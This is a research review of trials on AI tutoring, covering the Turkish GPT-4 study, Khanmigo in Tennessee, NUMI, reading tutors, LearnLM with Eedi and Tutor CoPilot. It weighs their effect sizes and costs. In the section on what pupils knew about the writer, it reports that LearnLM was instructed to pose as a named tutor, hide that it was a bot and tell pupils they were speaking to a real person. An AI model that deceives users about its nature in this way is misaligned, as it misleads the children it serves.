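During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48 percent higher than the group without AI, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI, and the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower.

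These percentages are relative to the average of the group without AI. If that group had averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, a score 17 percent lower would be about 50. The practice problems must also have been hard. Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so if another group did 127 percent better, the students without AI earned at most 44 percent of the marks. Students who find most of the problems too hard have a strong reason to ask for the answers.

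The exam result means that students who used GPT Base learned less from the session than classmates who had practised without AI, not that they forgot what they already knew. Bastani and colleagues think they used the chatbot as a "crutch", and The Hechinger Report notes that many of their messages just asked for the answer. It adds that the chatbot's mistakes may have contributed. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so wrong answers might do less harm in a repeat of the trial, but students might also rely even more on a chatbot that is nearly always right.

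GPT Tutor prevented the loss, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook, even though they had done more than twice as well in practice. People often cite it as evidence that hints work, but the trial cannshow why GPT Tutor was safer than GPT Base, because it differed both in withholding answers and in having the teachers' guidance.

Students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told the news site PsyPost that they had not expected harm.

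### Immediate answers against gradual hints

*Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared hints with answers more directly and found that answers worked better. The 199 participants were American college students with an average age of 32, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The material came from a graduate-level book on e-learning and covered the use of pictures alongside text in teaching. Participants did 13 exercises, eight of them multiple-choice, and an LLM commented on each answer they submitted.

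One group received comments that immediately gave the correct answer and explained it. The other group first got encouragement and hints, and saw the correct answer only if they continued to struggle. Both groups could revise and resubmit their answers.

The hints group did significantly worse on the final test. They found the feedback more encouraging and better at supporting their independence, but also reported more mental effort. In a mediation analysis, feeling encouraged was associated with higher scores, and needing three or more submissions on many exercises was associated with lower ones. On a multiple-choice question, a third submission may be little more than a guess among the remaining options. But people who understand less also need more attempts, so repeated submissions could be a sign of poor learning rather than its cause.

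Walker and colleagues see a conflict with the Turkish trial because they liken the immediate answers to a general chatbot's. This comparison is misleading. Cao's participants had to submit their own answer before getting any help, whereas GPT Base would solve a problem the student had not tried. The subject matter also differed. A clear explanation may be enough to teach a principle about pictures and text, but solving equations takes practice.

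### A ten-minute delay

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics text before a 25-question test. One group had only the text, a second also had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third got the same tutor only after ten minutes of reading. The researchers predicted that the third group would do best.

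The students with unrestricted access did best, scoring 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. The students who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two AI groups was 0.21 SD and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that the delay helped much, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

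Students with unrestricted access still read the text, spending an average of 5.7 minutes on it before asking their first question, then asked more as time went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues suspect that confusion had built up in the meantime. These students also had the tutor for only 15 minutes instead of 25, so the design cannot separate the effect of waiting from that of having less time with the tutor.

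The experiment may have overstated the tutor's benefit, because nobody could take notes or highlight the text. Students with only the text couldn't use note-taking, which beat a chatbot in the experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues. Access to the tutor, whether immediate or delayed, raised scores by 0.50 SD among students who cared less than average about avoiding boredom, but by almost nothing among the rest. Fischer and colleagues treat such subgroup comparisons as only suggestive.

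Another experiment on timing suggests the opposite. Rotter and colleagues (2026), whose work Walker and colleagues summarise, had 105 university students in Spain do three reading tasks. An algorithm that decided when to make a chatbot available led to higher scores than unrestricted access, but not significantly higher than having no chatbot.

### Does help harm when it replaces effort?

A common explanation for these mixed results is that AI help harms learning when it does the student's work and improves learning when it explains. This fits the finding from Turkey that students who could simply ask for answers learned less. It also fits a study by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. The AI group knew more, both immediately and a week later, and the gains lasted better among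 students who had mainly asked for explanations than among those who had mainly had the AI draft their essays. However, the students chose how to use the AI, so this last difference may reflect other differences between them.

Blasco and Charisi (2025) provide better evidence because they randomly assigned the kind of help. They gave 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain either a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step or one that gave only the solution. The students who saw the reasoning performed better.

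Other findings fit less well. In Cao's experiment, the group given hints put in more mental effort and learned less. The pupils in England were told to read actively for understanding, yet they did worst when they had only a chatbot to explain the text. In Fischer's experiment, requests for summaries and simplified explanations made up a larger share of messages from students with unrestricted access than from those who had to wait, and conceptual questions made up a smaller share, though both differences could be due to chance. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, questioning learners about their mistakes worked better than explaining the mistakes to them.

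It helps to look at how learners reached the correct answer in the Turkish trial and in Cao's experiment:

| AI help | How the learner reached the correct answer | Result on the unassisted test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | By asking for it | 17 percent lower than without AI |
| GPT Tutor | By working it out from hints | About the same as without AI |
| Immediate answers | By trying once, then reading the answer and an explanation | Higher than with gradual hints |
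| Gradual hints | By trying again after hints, or by reading the answer if that failed | Lower than with immediate answers |

All four results are compatible with letting learners try first, then explaining the answer before further attempts turn into guessing. Research on feedback from before LLMs also supports explaining the answer. A meta-analysis of 40 studies, cited by Cao and colleagues, found that feedback with an explanation had a much larger effect than feedback that gave only the correct answer or only marked the response right or wrong.

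The evidence for making learners try first is still limited. Singh and colleagues (2026) had 97 graduate students write hints for finding errors in computer code. Some could get AI hints at any time, some only after submitting their own, and some not at all. Having to submit their own hints first improved the hints students wrote, but the groups did not differ significantly on the learning test. With about 32 students in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of nearly half a standard deviation.

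Northcutt and colleagues also compared short instructions for AI tutors with longer ones that included having students attempt a problem before receiving hints. In a pilot with three models, students gained 8.9 points with the longer instructions and 14.3 with the short ones. With each of two newer models, students gained about four points more with the longer instructions, after adjustment. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the longer instructions also differed from the short ones in many other ways.

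None of these experiments tested the explanation directly, because researchers assigned students a tool or controlled when they could use it, but let them decide what to ask for. In the Turkish trial, for instance, some GPT Base users may have asked only for explanations and learned a lot. Islam and colleagues (2026) did assign a way of using AI, requiring some of their 42 undergraduates to answer questions before consulting it, but they measured students' trust in the AI rather than their learning. A direct test would give every student the same chatbot, randomly assign some to request only explanations and others to request finished solutions, and then test both groups without it. The researchers would also have to check the conversations, since students told to ask for explanations may still ask for the answer.

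So far, the evidence for making learners attempt a problem is stronger than the evidence for making them work through a long series of hints. This matters for products such as Khanmigo, which is designed to withhold answers. A learner who has made a serious attempt and is still stuck may do better with a full explanation than with another hint.

### Beyond the first session

Most of these experiments tested students within minutes of the lesson, and the exceptions leave it unclear how long the gains last. Besides Contractor and Reyes's test after a week, Heldreth and colleagues (2026) tested 58 American high school students three to seven days after a neuroscience lesson. Those who had used an interactive AI version of a textbook still scored higher than those who had used a static digital one. Barcaui (2025) waited 45 days before giving 85 Brazilian business students a surprise test on a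 topic they had prepared for a presentation. Those who had used ChatGPT scored lower, but they had also spent only 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the others, which could explain much of the gap.

Short experiments also provide little evidence of how students behave unsupervised. Fischer's participants could not open other websites or finish early. Northcutt and colleagues excluded 186 sessions in which people had barely used the AI tutor. Including nearly all of these sessions hardly changed their estimate, but the share of pupils who ignore the tutor could be far larger at a school. If a tutor withholds answers, a pupil at home can also open an ordinary chatbot in another tab. Records from the maths platform ALEKS suggest that many students have used ChatGPT to skip practice.

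Habits take longer to form than these experiments last. Over a year, pupils who rely on a chatbot might notice their exam marks falling and change how they use it, or they might stop attempting hard problems. Interest can also fade: Fischer and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which students' interest in language tasks with an AI partner dropped sharply after the first task. A tutor that holds a student's attention for an hour in a laboratory may have much less effect by the tenth week of term.

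## Trials in ordinary school lessons: how much pupils use the tutor

Over a school year, an AI tutor's effect depends heavily on how often pupils use it. The largest study of this is the Khanmigo trial by Oreopoulos and Low, which ran from 2024 to 2026 in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils were behind in maths and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of four to eight with a teacher or specialist. The tutor therefore required no extra time from the schools or the pupils.

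Within each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The platform matched exercises to each pupil's latest score on MAP, a maths test the district gives three times a year, and pupils could open Khanmigo in a chat window on the exercise page. The other grades continued with small-group teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the 18 schools, practice software such as IXL or Zearn that had no conversational AI. Because the assignment applied to grades, some pupils changed groups when they moved up a year. About a quarter of the second year's comparison group had used Khan Academy the year before, which would make the measured effect slightly too small if their earlier gains lasted.

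### A gain of 0.06 SD a year

The programme probably raised MAP scores a little. The estimated effect of assignment was about 0.06 SD a year over two years, combining 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.13. The evidence is clearer in a term-by-term analysis, which uses more test results and shows a gain of 1.3 percentile ranks per term (p = 0.04), although a more cautious method gives a p-value of 0.051.

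Pupils practised for about 6 hours in the first year and 11 in the second. The extra practice may explain why results were better in the second year, but the difference could also be chance. Pupils' MAP scores determined which exercises they got, so the practice may have suited the MAP test unusually well. The state exam has no such link to Khan Academy, but its results were not yet available when the paper appeared in August 2026.

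Oreopoulos and Low also estimate that a full year of participation was worth 0.14 SD in the second year. Many pupils had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions, and those in the assigned grades were in them for only about 60 percent of the terms studied. Dividing 0.084 by 0.6 gives 0.14. The interval widens in the same proportion and runs from about zero to 0.28. The calculation assumes that pupils stopped benefiting once they left the programme. If they continued to benefit, 0.14 is too high.

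Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers the 0.14 figure and argues that the lower ones understate the result. He is right that most schools in the trial used rival software in the comparison grades, which is a harder test than a comparison with no software. Less convincingly, he describes 0.14 as the gain among pupils who stayed in the sessions all year. The researchers deliberately avoided that comparison because pupils left when their scores rose, so those who remained in the assigned grades would disproportionately be the ones the programme had not helped. For a district, 0.06 to 0.08 SD is the better guide.

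### What pupils sent to Khanmigo

Message records from the second year cover 563 pupils and about 100,000 exercise sessions, each being one pupil's work on one exercise. Of these pupils, 96 percent sent the tutor at least one message. That is far more than usual. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only about 15 percent of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. But the median pupil in the trial messaged the tutor on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

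Pupils who wrote to Khanmigo after a mistake typically sent three messages. Across all sessions, about 39 percent of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13 percent were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9 percent were off topic. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and pupils rarely started a mathematical discussion themselves. Bare answers don't necessarily show low effort, because Khanmigo asks questions that call for them.

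### Why the trial cannot isolate Khanmigo

The assigned grades got Khanmigo along with a different practice platform, exercises matched to their test scores and a uniform plan for each session. Any of these could have produced the gain. To isolate the tutor's effect, the trial would have needed a third group using Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off.

Oreopoulos and Low therefore looked for indirect evidence, and most of it favours practice as the explanation. They cite an earlier study of Khan Academy without AI, by Eames and colleagues, which estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time most efficiently. At those rates, 10.8 hours of practice would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The trial's second-year effect of 0.08 SD is within that range, so practice alone could explain it. Khanmigo may still have contributed,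 because Eames and colleagues found smaller gains per hour for weaker pupils, and the pupils in this trial were weak. But close supervision could equally explain why they did better than those smaller gains would predict.

Within the assigned grades, pupils who mastered more skills gained more on the test. Pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo also gained slightly more, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of skills mastered. That adjustment may hide some of Khanmigo's benefit, since a tutor is supposed to raise scores by helping pupils master skills. Pupils also chose how much to chat, so neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted result measures the tutor's effect.

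### What $15 a pupil buys

The $15 per pupil per year covers only the licence. Prices have fallen quickly. THE Journal's *Khan Academy Cuts District Price of Khanmigo AI Teaching Assistant* (2023) reports a cut from $60 to $35 in November 2023. At $15 for a gain of 0.06 SD, a gain of 0.1 SD costs about $25. Oreopoulos and Low expect intensive human tutoring to have an effect of 0.2 to 0.4 SD. At the price of Saga's programme in Chicago, a gain of 0.1 SD from such tutoring would cost roughly $900 to $2,200.

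The comparison assumes that the district already pays for the sessions and the adults who run them. A school without them would also have to pay those salaries. Because the trial could not separate Khanmigo's effect from the practice platform's, nobody knows how much of the $25 worth of learning comes from the AI.

### The same lesson with and without AI

A companion experiment in the same district did separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the practice. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes a single lesson in March 2026 in which nearly 7,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 used NUMI, a maths practice platform the team had built for research. All pupils got videos, practice questions and immediate marking. Pupils without AI saw a worked solution after a mistake. For pupils with AI, the tutor opened automatically after the first mistake and some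 later ones, and took them through the problem step by step. They could also click for help with the first step, which gave them two options to choose from.

The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to work with or without AI and, separately, with or without mastery progression, which required pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. They reasoned that pupils who can skip ahead after a mistake have little reason to work through an explanation. The lesson had two exercises, and pupils took a four-question test about a week later.

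| Group | Questions done in first exercise | Got three in a row | Minutes on first exercise | Right answers a week later, practised topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, free to move on | 5.2 | 30% | 9.0 | 39% |
| AI, free to move on | 4.2 | 28% | 10.6 | 37% |
| No AI, mastery progression | 9.8 | 58% | 15.7 | 37% |
| AI, mastery progression | 6.9 | 57% | 16.9 | 39% |

AI slowed pupils down. Under mastery progression, pupils with AI did about three fewer questions in the first exercise than those without. They recovered better from mistakes: they were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next attempt right and needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, although doing so took them almost three minutes longer. These recovery figures are less reliable than a comparison of all pupils, because the AI also prevented some mistakes, so the mistakes in the two groups differ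 somewhat.

The effect on learning was small and uncertain. Oreopoulos and colleagues emphasise the first exercise under mastery progression because nearly every pupil reached it. A week later, 40.2 percent of pupils with AI correctly answered the test question on that exercise, compared with 37.0 percent of those without (p = 0.065). The two groups scored about the same on a matching question about a topic they had not practised, which is consistent with the AI having helped with the practised topic.

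The results for both exercises together, in the last column of the table, are less encouraging. Pupils with both AI and mastery progression, which required three correct answers in a row, did no better than pupils with neither. Among pupils with mastery progression, the AI group's lead comes partly from the weak results of those without AI. There is some statistical evidence that AI works better with mastery progression than without it, but it weakens once the researchers subtract each pupil's score on the topic they had not practised.

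Mastery progression on its own nearly doubled the share of pupils who answered three questions in a row correctly, but it did not improve results on the later test. Some pupils probably reached three by guessing or by getting used to one type of question. The requirement also left less time for the rest of the lesson. Only 56 percent of pupils who had to meet it started the second exercise, compared with 78 percent of the others.

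The experiment covered only one lesson and a four-question test, so it can't establish what a year of tutoring would do, but it does suggest how much low use could reduce the benefit. Pupils used Khanmigo in only 17 percent of the sessions where they made a mistake. If it helped as much as NUMI's tutor whenever they used it, raising the chance of a right answer after a mistake by 8.5 percentage points, the average improvement would be about 1.4 points. Even a much better tutor would hardly change that average unless pupils used it more.

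### A reading tutor in elementary schools

Use was lower still in the two trials of an AI reading tutor that Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Access is Not Enough*. The first involved 174 children in grades 1 to 5 in after-school programmes, and the second involved 181 children in grades 1 to 3 during the school day. All were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. The researchers randomly assigned some children to work alone and others in small groups with a helper, who encouraged them and dealt with technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were programme staff in the first trial and middle-school pupils in the second.

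Children working alone averaged 2.2 minutes a week on the platform in the first trial and 5.2 in the second. The platform's provider says that benefits typically begin at 30 minutes a week. The averages include children who never used the platform, who made up 39 percent in the first trial and 47 percent in the second. In the weeks when children did use it, they spent about 13 minutes on it in the first trial and 26 in the second, but they used it in only four or five weeks of programmes that lasted 14 to 31 weeks. Low use may therefore have been due as much to sessions not taking place as to children not paying attention in them.

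Helpers added about one minute a week in the first trial, which could be due to chance, and 4.4 minutes in the second. Children with helpers also read 71 to 80 percent more stories, even though the helpers spent part of each session talking. But the extra time over the whole programme came to about 22 minutes in the first trial and 98 in the second, and reading scores did not improve.

Every child had access to the platform, so Robinson and colleagues could test whether helpers made a difference, but not whether the AI tutor teaches reading. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). Among children working alone, those who used the platform were more likely to have been good readers already.

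Setting pupils a definite task may get better results. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026), pupils in English secondary schools had one 30-minute activity a week for four weeks on Medly, an AI tutor for the GCSE science exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils in the comparison group were meant to revise the same topic for the same length of time, in any way they liked. Those assigned to Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher.

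That is several times the effect in the Khanmigo trial, but the two are hard to compare. Medly's test had five questions on the topic pupils had just revised, while MAP covers maths broadly. About 31 percent of the pupils in the Medly trial never took the final test, and more of these were in the comparison group than in the Medly group. The Medly trial also compared a set task with free revision, so part of the gain may come from being told exactly what to do rather than from the AI.

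### Why pupils do not ask for help

Pupils don't need a tutor's help with every mistake. A pupil who drops a minus sign may notice it as soon as the program marks the answer wrong. Khan Academy also offers written hints and worked examples, and pupils in the Tennessee trial had a teacher in the room. It was therefore sometimes reasonable for pupils not to message the tutor after a mistake, but the message records cannot show how often.

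But pupils also fail to ask when they do need help, and this problem is older than LLMs. Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics*, cite a review by Aleven and colleagues which found that students often don't seek help when they need it, or click through hints until the answer appears. A chat window makes asking harder because pupils have to put the difficulty into words. A pupil who thinks −3x = 12 gives x = 4 has no reason to ask about negative coefficients. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, says in the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* that "Students aren't great at asking questions well."

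Pupils in Tennessee clicked on suggested prompts, which should have made wording a question much easier, but overall use stayed low. This suggests that wording was not the main obstacle and that many pupils did not want a conversation. A tutor that withholds answers means more work for pupils when they may want to be finished. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana who tried Khanmigo, told the same reporter that pupils found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and would not give them the answer.

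Khan Academy's own experiments also suggest that motivation matters. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, tested changes to Khanmigo by randomly assigning conversations to different versions. One change made Khanmigo give away the final answer 86 percent less often, but pupils' active engagement fell by 18 percent, apparently because more of them kept asking for the answer. After such changes, pupils soon found new ways to get answers from it. Khanmigo's results improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, when no teacher was requiring pupils to log on and a larger share of users were probably the more motivated pupils.

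In these experiments, pupils did about 3 percent better on the next question they tried without help when Khanmigo had information on how well they had mastered the prerequisite skills and could suggest reviewing them. Udeshi and colleagues put the combined improvement from all their changes at 10 percent. But this measure covers only pupils who have just used Khanmigo, so it can rise without any benefit to those who never open the chat.

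### Opening the tutor automatically

Khan Academy responded to low use by making Khanmigo open by default shortly after an exercise page loaded, so pupils no longer had to click to open the chat. The change took effect on January 29, 2026, during the Tennessee trial. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in the share of sessions with a message, the share with both a mistake and a message, or the number of messages per conversation. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else that spring could have hidden an effect.

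NUMI's tutor opened automatically at a more useful moment, right after a mistake. Pupils with AI and mastery progression averaged 2.3 walkthroughs per lesson, and about 42 percent typed at least one substantive message about maths. Automatic help can therefore reach pupils who might not have asked for it. But no group in the experiment had the same AI tutor with a button to open it, so the results cannot show how much the automatic opening contributed.

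Kotalwar and colleagues compared a tutor that waits to be asked with one that can also step in, using 117 adults who solved calculus problems on paper while a phone camera filmed the page. Both of these versions could see the work, while a third relied on typed messages alone. Test scores did not differ detectably among the three groups, but with about 39 people in each, the study could have missed a fairly large effect. People who got unrequested help mostly found it supportive, and about a third wanted more of it. An exploratory analysis hinted that such help might benefit those who knew least at the start, who would also be expected to have the most trouble asking for it.

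After the Tennessee trial ended, Khan Academy gave its school districts a redesigned version in which Khanmigo asks pupils to explain how they reached an answer. Khan acknowledges in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that pupils can still decline. None of the experiments that Udeshi and colleagues describe tests the effect of having the tutor open automatically. A trial could test this by giving every pupil the same tutor, randomly choosing whether it opens after a mistake or only when the pupil asks for it, and testing the pupils without AI at the end of the year.

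## Trials in which a human tutor works with the AI

The helpers in the reading trials encouraged children but did not teach. In other trials, trained tutors share the teaching with an AI, usually in one of two ways. Suppose the pupil who thinks −3x = 12 gives x = 4 is messaging an online tutoring service. The AI may draft a reply asking what number is multiplying x, and a tutor then sends, edits or replaces the draft. Alternatively, the tutor runs the conversation and can press a button to see replies suggested by the AI, then choose whether to use one.

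### A tutor approves every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of the first arrangement with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching. Eedi is a maths platform whose multiple-choice questions have wrong options that each match a known misconception, so LearnLM did not have to work out the pupil's mistake from the conversation.

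The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to get a prewritten hint after a wrong answer and 74 to get a chat. For each chat, the platform then chose at random whether a tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them for a tutor to check. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, wrote the messages in some chats and checked LearnLM's drafts in others.

Tutors approved 76.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or after changing one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Most drafts were therefore acceptable, though a busy tutor may approve a draft they could have improved. About 44 percent of the edits adjusted the pace, typically to let a pupil move on after finding the answer. LearnLM tended to keep asking why the answer was right, and one tutor described pupils responding by asking if they could go.

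| Help after a wrong answer | Right on retrying the question | Right on any later try at the topic | Right first time on the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a tutor's approval | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The retry is weak evidence of learning, because pupils had just discussed that question. Performance on the next topic is a better test, although it was measured with a single four-option question. On that question, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after a LearnLM chat than after a chat with a tutor alone. The 95 percent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Supervised LearnLM was therefore probably at least about as good as a tutor alone on this measure, but the trial does not show that it was better.

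The advantage of both kinds of chat over hints is harder to interpret because pupils could cancel a chat, and the analysis counts cancelled chats as hints. If the pupils who cancelled were less motivated, hints would look less effective than they were.

#### What pupils knew about the writer

When asking for consent, the researchers told pupils that their tutors might use AI, but pupils could not tell during a chat whether LearnLM was involved. The developers instructed LearnLM to use a tutor's name and not to reveal that it was a bot. They also gave it a sample reply telling rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person, which was true only in that a tutor approved each message.

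Hiding the AI made the comparison fairer, since pupils' opinions of AI could not affect how they responded. But the trial therefore can't show how pupils treat a tutor they know is an AI. They might be quicker to ignore it or less embarrassed to admit confusion.

The developers of the model and the platform ran the study. Eedi's chief executive, Ben Caulfield, called it "the first definitive proof" of safe, high-quality AI teaching in an Eedi press release, but the company later described the findings as "signposts, not conclusions".

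#### Five errors and no harmful messages

The researchers report five factual errors and no harmful content in LearnLM's drafts. In one, LearnLM misquoted a pupil's answer, and in another it wrote the word "triangle" in Chinese characters. But the reviewers checked only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or replaced, so the count leaves out any error that a tutor missed and sent to a pupil.

The trial found no harmful drafts among 3,617, but they could still occur at a low rate. If one draft in 1,200 were harmful, a sample of this size would still contain none about one time in 20. With about eight drafts per chat, that rate would mean a harmful draft in roughly one chat in 150. Tutors also corrected LearnLM during the chats, so the trial does not show what would have happened without them.

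#### How much time approval saves

After the trial, six tutors took part in an informal simulation, with six others playing pupils. Chats took 5.1 minutes when LearnLM drafted the messages and 3.9 minutes when it didn't, but tutors could handle 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM instead of 2.3. That works out to about 41 chats an hour with LearnLM and 35 without it, which reduces the cost per chat from about £1.00 to £0.86.

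Less than half a penny of that £0.86 pays for the AI, and the rest pays for the tutor's time. Because tutors still approve every message, the saving is only about 14 percent. Large savings would require tutors to check fewer messages or none, which the trial did not test.

### The second Eedi trial

A larger trial began in spring 2026. Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week study of 1,525 pupils in ten UK schools. Results were due that summer, but none had appeared by early December.

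The design fixes several weaknesses of the first trial. According to the registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each pupil gets the same kind of help throughout, and the main outcome is STAR Maths, a standardised test from another company. One group gets prewritten material, one gets a human tutor alone, and two get supervised AI. In one of the AI groups, the AI also receives information about the pupil's past performance and misconceptions.

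The trial could still miss a small effect. According to its registration, the planned sample of 1,200 pupils gives only a 59 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI groups, the comparison the researchers care about most. The trial also has no group that uses the AI without supervision.

A trial planned for the 2026–27 school year will also test Eedi's platform, with about 5,900 pupils in 236 classes, according to J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap*. Teachers in the classes that get Eedi will also receive emails with teaching tips, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Bridging the Gap*, so the trial will measure the combined effect of Eedi and the emails.

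### A tutor asks for suggestions

The main trial of human tutors working with AI took place in a school district in the southern United States from March to May 2024. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied 783 online tutors and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6, most from low-income families. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the tutors a button in the chat window that brought up three replies written by GPT-4. Tutors could edit them, ask for new ones or choose another approach, such as a worked example or a simpler question.

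Each session ended with a short test that pupils took without the tutor's help and had to pass before starting the next topic. Pupils passed in 66 percent of sessions when their tutor had Tutor CoPilot and in 62 percent without it. The study assigned the tool by tutor, but its main analysis does not fully account for differences between tutors. A model that does so gives a gain of 3.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points, so the gain is probably real but could be very small.

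Tutors used the button in 29 percent of the sessions where they had it. Dividing the 4-point effect by 0.29 gives an estimated effect of about 14 points from using the button. That estimate would be too high if tutors reused ideas from earlier suggestions in the other sessions or benefited from their training in the tool.

#### Did weaker tutors benefit more?

Among the tutors whom the company had rated lowest, the students' pass rate rose from 56 to 65 percent. This nine-point gain, though often cited, is not firm evidence that AI helps weaker tutors most. In the researchers' model, the benefit was 5.9 points larger for the lowest-rated tutors than for the highest-rated, with a margin of error of about seven points, so the difference could be due to chance. A larger benefit for weaker tutors is still plausible, since a good tutor needs fewer suggestions.

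Better questioning doesn't obviously explain the overall gain either. Tutors with the tool were about 10 percent more likely, in relative terms, to ask pupils to explain their thinking. *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, wrongly gives the increase as 10 percentage points. Such requests made up only about 3 percent of tutors' messages, so the increase amounts to roughly one extra request every six sessions. Tutors also gave less generic praise, and the tool's suggestions may have improved their explanations in ways the researchers' categories do not capture.

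#### Small gains at a low cost

Wang and colleagues had planned to use the end-of-year MAP maths test as their main outcome. They switched to the session tests because pupils kept changing tutors, so pupils differed little in how much they had benefited from the tool. They found no effect on MAP scores, but the margin of error was about 0.1 SD.

The researchers estimate that a full year with Tutor CoPilot would raise MAP scores by 0.024 SD. They multiply 30 sessions by a gain of 0.04 tests passed per session to get 1.2 extra tests passed, then assume each adds 0.02 SD. The 0.02 figure comes from a correlation, and pupils who pass more tests may do better on MAP for other reasons. Confirming an effect this small would take about 16,000 pupils.

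The tool costs about $20 per tutor per year on top of the tutor's pay, so even a tiny gain could be worthwhile for a service that already employs tutors. GPT-4 is far behind current models, but the tutors' main complaint was only partly about the model's ability. They said its suggestions were sometimes too advanced for the pupil's grade, which is as much a problem of matching the pupil's level. One of the lead authors worked part-time for the tutoring company.

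### Tutors who join pupils working on software

A tutor can also look after several pupils while each practises on a computer. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) studied how tutors should divide their time among 635 pupils at one American middle school. In the autumn, pupils used IXL, an adaptive practice platform, without tutors. In the spring, university students joined them as tutors by video twice a week. Tutors approached pupils who had scored below the median on the previous year's state test, while those above the median had to ask for help.

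Among pupils near the median, time on IXL rose by 25 percent, and growth on the MAP test rose by 61 percent of the national norm. That norm is three or four points from winter to spring, so the increase was about two points, or a little over 0.1 SD.

The researchers did not assign anyone at random. Another weakness is that the winter test both ends the autumn period and starts the spring one. If the average winter score were one point too low, perhaps because pupils were tired in December, autumn growth would look a point smaller and spring growth a point larger, which could account for most of the improvement. Average scores also rose unevenly between winter and spring, by 13 points in grade 5 but only by about the expected amount in grades 6 and 7, although all three grades had tutors.

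The study does not establish whether tutors should approach pupils or wait for them to ask. The two groups did not differ significantly at the median. Gurung and colleagues take this as a sign that the median is a suitable dividing line, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference. Tutors also spent about 7.5 minutes a session with each pupil they approached, compared with one to three minutes with the others.

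The evidence is stronger for having a tutor and a program take turns. Gurung and colleagues summarise a year-long randomised trial by Bhatt and colleagues in which each tutor had four pupils. The tutor taught two of them while the other two used practice software, and the pairs swapped the next day. State test scores rose by 0.23 SD compared with ordinary schooling. A similar trial of human tutoring without the software found a gain of 0.26 SD, and the alternating version cost about 30 percent less. Although they come from separate trials, these results suggest that software can replace half of the tutoring hours with little loss. A remote version, tested by Ready and colleagues, had an average effect of only 0.05 SD, and pupils' use of the software varied widely.

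### Is the evidence strongest for AI that supports tutors?

*AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (August 2026), a brief from Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator, concludes that research supports using AI to help tutors rather than replace them. However, it gives its highest rating only to human tutoring without AI in the sessions. It describes the evidence as "emergent" for human tutors with AI support, AI tutoring with human support, and AI alone.

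Much of the case for AI support therefore rests on decades of research on tutors who worked without AI. Direct evidence that AI suggestions improve learning comes mainly from the Tutor CoPilot study, which Susanna Loeb co-wrote, as she did the brief. Its gain on short tests is better established than LearnLM's advantage over tutors alone, but neither study found an effect on a broad test. Bhatt's trial did find one, but its software taught pupils directly instead of advising the tutor.

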